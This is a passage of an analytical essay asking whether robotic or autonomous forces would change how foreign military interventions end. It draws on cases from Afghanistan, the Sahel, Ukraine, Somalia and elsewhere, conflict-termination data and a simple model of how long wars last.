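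The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of an intervener's aims, because interveners that need compliance are often fighting guerrillas in countries with weak governments, where any aim would be hard to achieve.

### Afghanistan: leaving after the deaths had fallen

The United States withdrew from Afghanistan when very few Americans were dying there. American combat deaths fell from more than 400 in 2010 to fewer than 20 a year from 2015. The United States agreed with the Taliban in February 2020 to leave, and President Biden announced the final withdrawal in April 2021. No American died in combat between the agreement and 26 August 2021, when a bomber killed 13 service members at Kabul airport during the evacuation. The last American aircraft left five days later, and the historian Donald Stoker writes in *Are We at War?* that the United States "was leaving in defeat".

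This evidence that casualties were not the limit is weaker than it seems, because the Taliban had stopped attacking American troops in return for a promise to leave. Biden argued that breaking the promise would restart the attacks and force him to send thousands more soldiers. Trump, who made the agreement, had benefited from the anger that Kriner and Shen describe. A robotic force would have undercut Biden's argument, because he would not have had to send more soldiers.

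The United States also seems to have lost its willingness to fight. After withdrawing, it could have kept bombing the Taliban from bases in the Gulf at almost no risk to its own people, but it acknowledged only one strike in Afghanistan over the following year, which killed al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in July 2022. There was no longer an Afghan government to defend, and its collapse had more to do with Afghan politics than with American losses. Biden also said the United States had long since achieved its original purpose of punishing al-Qaeda and stopping attacks from Afghanistan.

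### The Sahel: hosts who wanted France out

France sent troops to Mali in January 2013 to stop jihadist groups from advancing south, and succeeded within weeks. It then stayed to fight them across the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, with up to 5,100 troops, and lost 58 soldiers in about ten years. From December 2019 it also used armed Reaper drones. French forces killed the leader of al-Qaeda's North African branch in 2020 and the leader of the Islamic State's local branch in 2021.

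The insurgency, which began in northern Mali in 2012, still spread to central Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger. In January 2021, after five French soldiers had died within a week, a poll found for the first time that a slight majority of French people opposed the operation. That June, President Macron announced that France would shrink it. Casualties probably played some part in that decision.

Host governments did more than French casualties to end the intervention. Soldiers seized power in Mali in 2020 and again in 2021, then hired Russian mercenaries and expelled the French ambassador. France left Mali in August 2022. Military governments in Burkina Faso and Niger then told French troops to leave, and the last of them left Niger in December 2023. France could have kept its bases only by fighting the states it had come to help. With more drones and fewer soldiers, it would have needed their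 airfields just as much, and it might have been even less popular. In January 2021, a French air strike that followed hours of drone surveillance killed 19 civilians at a wedding in the Malian village of Bounti, according to UN investigators.

### Russia: accepting enormous losses

Russia has kept fighting a weaker state, Ukraine, despite losses that should have stopped it if Hinton's argument were right. It suffered around 34,000 casualties in March 2026 alone, including wounded soldiers, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026* (2026). The Soviet Union left Afghanistan after nine years and about 15,000 deaths. The war in Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people on both sides in 2025, about 62% of the world's battle deaths, according to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026).

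Mack's theory partly explains this. President Putin treats the war as a matter of Russia's survival, so it does not have to compete with other goals, and the state punishes people who protest. But even Putin has tried to shield the public from the war. When Russia called up 300,000 men in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of people left the country. The government then relied mainly on volunteers, many from poor regions, and paid them several times a normal wage.

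Robots would also save money and men for a government that accepts heavy losses, such as Russia's. But accepting those losses has not brought Russia victory. The government in Kyiv, which Russia set out to replace, was still in power and fighting in late 2026.

Autocracies can instead be limited by their soldiers. Portugal's dictatorship could ignore voters, and it fought in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau for more than a decade. In April 1974 junior officers tired of those wars overthrew it, and Portugal gave up its colonies. Mack also notes that by the end of the Vietnam War American units were mutinying and some soldiers were murdering officers who sent them on dangerous patrols. Autonomous weapons would not mutiny or murder officers.

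### Somalia: a war with almost no end in sight

Machines might affect only how long a war lasts, not whether a country intervenes or how the war ends. The best example is Somalia, where the United States has attacked al-Shabaab, a jihadist movement allied to al-Qaeda, since 2007 and has used drones since 2011. The campaign has continued under four presidents, with 63 American strikes in 2019 and more than 100 in 2025. Al-Shabaab has killed only a handful of Americans in that time.

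Al-Shabaab still governs much of the countryside and raises more than $100 million a year, largely by taxing people and goods. In 2025 it retook towns in central Somalia that it had lost three years earlier. But it has not taken Mogadishu, the capital, and it might well have done so without the strikes and the African Union troops who have defended the city since 2007. The American campaign has succeeded so far if its aim is to stop al-Shabaab from ruling Somalia, but it has not defeated the group in nearly two decades.

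The war in Somalia has been safe for Americans partly because others did the dangerous work. In 2013 a senior UN official said that up to 3,000 African Union peacekeepers might have died there since 2007. Robots could replace some of those soldiers. Judging by the record of the strikes, they would make it easier to prevent defeat indefinitely without bringing victory closer, as Gartzke's theory of indecisive machine wars predicts.

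### Do wars still end in victory?

Somalia seems typical of how wars now end. According to the Institute for Economics & Peace, 49% of conflicts involving a state ended in a clear victory in the 1970s, compared with about 9% in the 2010s. The share ending in a peace agreement fell from 23% to about 4%. Vision of Humanity's *The Rise of Endless Wars* reports that the share classified as ending in "low activity" grew from around 20% to nearly 70%.

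The method exaggerates this decline. The numbers come from an Uppsala dataset, whose rules Kreutz (2021) explains in the *UCDP Conflict Termination Dataset Codebook*. A conflict counts as active in any calendar year when it kills at least 25 people in battle, and it ends when a year passes with fewer. The dataset records a government victory only if the government comprehensively defeats its opponents, who may surrender or announce that they have given up. If the government kills or arrests most of them and the rest go into hiding, the dataset codes the ending as "low activity". Kreutz says that such endings may reflect military success, a turn to nonviolent methods or quarrels among the rebels, and that the data do not show which.

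If every low-activity ending were really a military success, the share of conflicts ending in success would have risen from about 69% in the 1970s to about 79% in the 2010s. That assumption is certainly too generous, but the trend depends heavily on how these endings are classified, and nobody has broken them down. A long, weak insurgency can also be counted several times, because each lull ends an episode and each return above 25 deaths starts a new one. The shares exclude wars that have not ended.

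Drones cannot have caused the decline, since most of it happened before many states had them. The Institute for Economics & Peace counts 16 states using armed drones in 2018 and 40 in 2023, and the data on how wars end stop in 2019. Foreign involvement is a more plausible cause. The number of civil wars with outside troops has risen by more than 175% since 2010, and the institute argues that rival sponsors give each side enough help to avoid losing. Cheap robots would let more states provide such help.

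### When does outlasting an opponent count as winning?

A simple model shows when an intervener's patience can win a war and when it only prolongs it. Suppose that each year the insurgents have a fixed chance of losing, by collapsing or accepting the intervener's terms, the intervener has a fixed chance of giving up, and the two never happen in the same year. The intervener's chance of winning is then the insurgents' yearly chance of losing divided by the sum of the two chances, and the war's average length in years is one divided by that sum.

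| Situation | Insurgents collapse, per year | Intervener quits, per year | Intervener wins | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 5% | 15% | 25% | 5 years |
| Machines, same pressure on the insurgents | 5% | 5% | 50% | 10 years |
| Machines that learn less from residents | 1% | 5% | 17% | 17 years |
| Machines, insurgents with a safe refuge | 0% | 5% | 0% | 20 years |

If machines only make the intervener more patient, as in the second row, they double both its chance of winning and the length of the war. But if machines also put less pressure on the insurgents, because they lack the contact with residents that Lyall and Wilson think is essential, the war lasts more than three times as long and the intervener is less likely to win. In this example, machines help only if the insurgents' chance of collapse falls by less than two thirds. If the insurgents will never collapse,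 being more patient doesn't make the intervener more likely to win.

Some insurgencies do collapse after many years. UNITA, a rebel movement in Angola, made peace within weeks of its leader's death in 2002, after 27 years of civil war. Sri Lanka destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009 after 26 years. Ben Connable and Martin Libicki (2010) studied 89 insurgencies for RAND and found that they lasted about ten years on average and that governments' chances improved slightly over time. But most of these governments were fighting at home and could not leave. The Taliban had a refuge in Pakistan, and the Afghan government was not getting closer to surviving on its own, so if the United States had stayed another ten years, it would probably only have delayed the same defeat.

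An intervener that wants only to hold an oilfield, or to keep a hostile movement out of a capital city, succeeds for as long as it stays. If it has larger aims, and its gains would disappear once the autonomous weapons left, it has only delayed losing them.

### When only money is at stake

Strong states have sometimes ended their support for a war because of money, even when none of their soldiers were dying. American combat troops had left South Vietnam by 1973. In 1974 Congress cut military aid to $700 million, about half of what the administration had requested, and South Vietnam fell in April 1975. The Soviet Union withdrew its troops from Afghanistan in 1989 but kept supplying Mohammad Najibullah's government, which fell in April 1992, months after the Soviet Union broke up and the supplies stopped.

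Money is a weaker restraint on a rich country that is not in crisis. The war in Afghanistan cost roughly $350 a year for each American household, but the government borrowed the money and cut taxes during the war, so most households never noticed. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in *Taxing Wars* (2018) that borrowing for wars instead of levying special taxes gives the public less reason to hold leaders to account, which lets wars go on longer. A robotic war paid for by borrowing would spare voters both casualties and war taxes, the burdens they are most likely to feel, though the enemy might still be able to raise prices at home, as Iran did with petrol.

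Interveners that depend on other countries are much more exposed to outside pressure. In 1949, while the Netherlands was fighting nationalists in Indonesia, the United States threatened to cut off the Marshall Plan aid that was paying for Dutch recovery from the Second World War. The Dutch gave up the colony that December. Autonomous weapons would not have helped them, because they would still have needed the aid.
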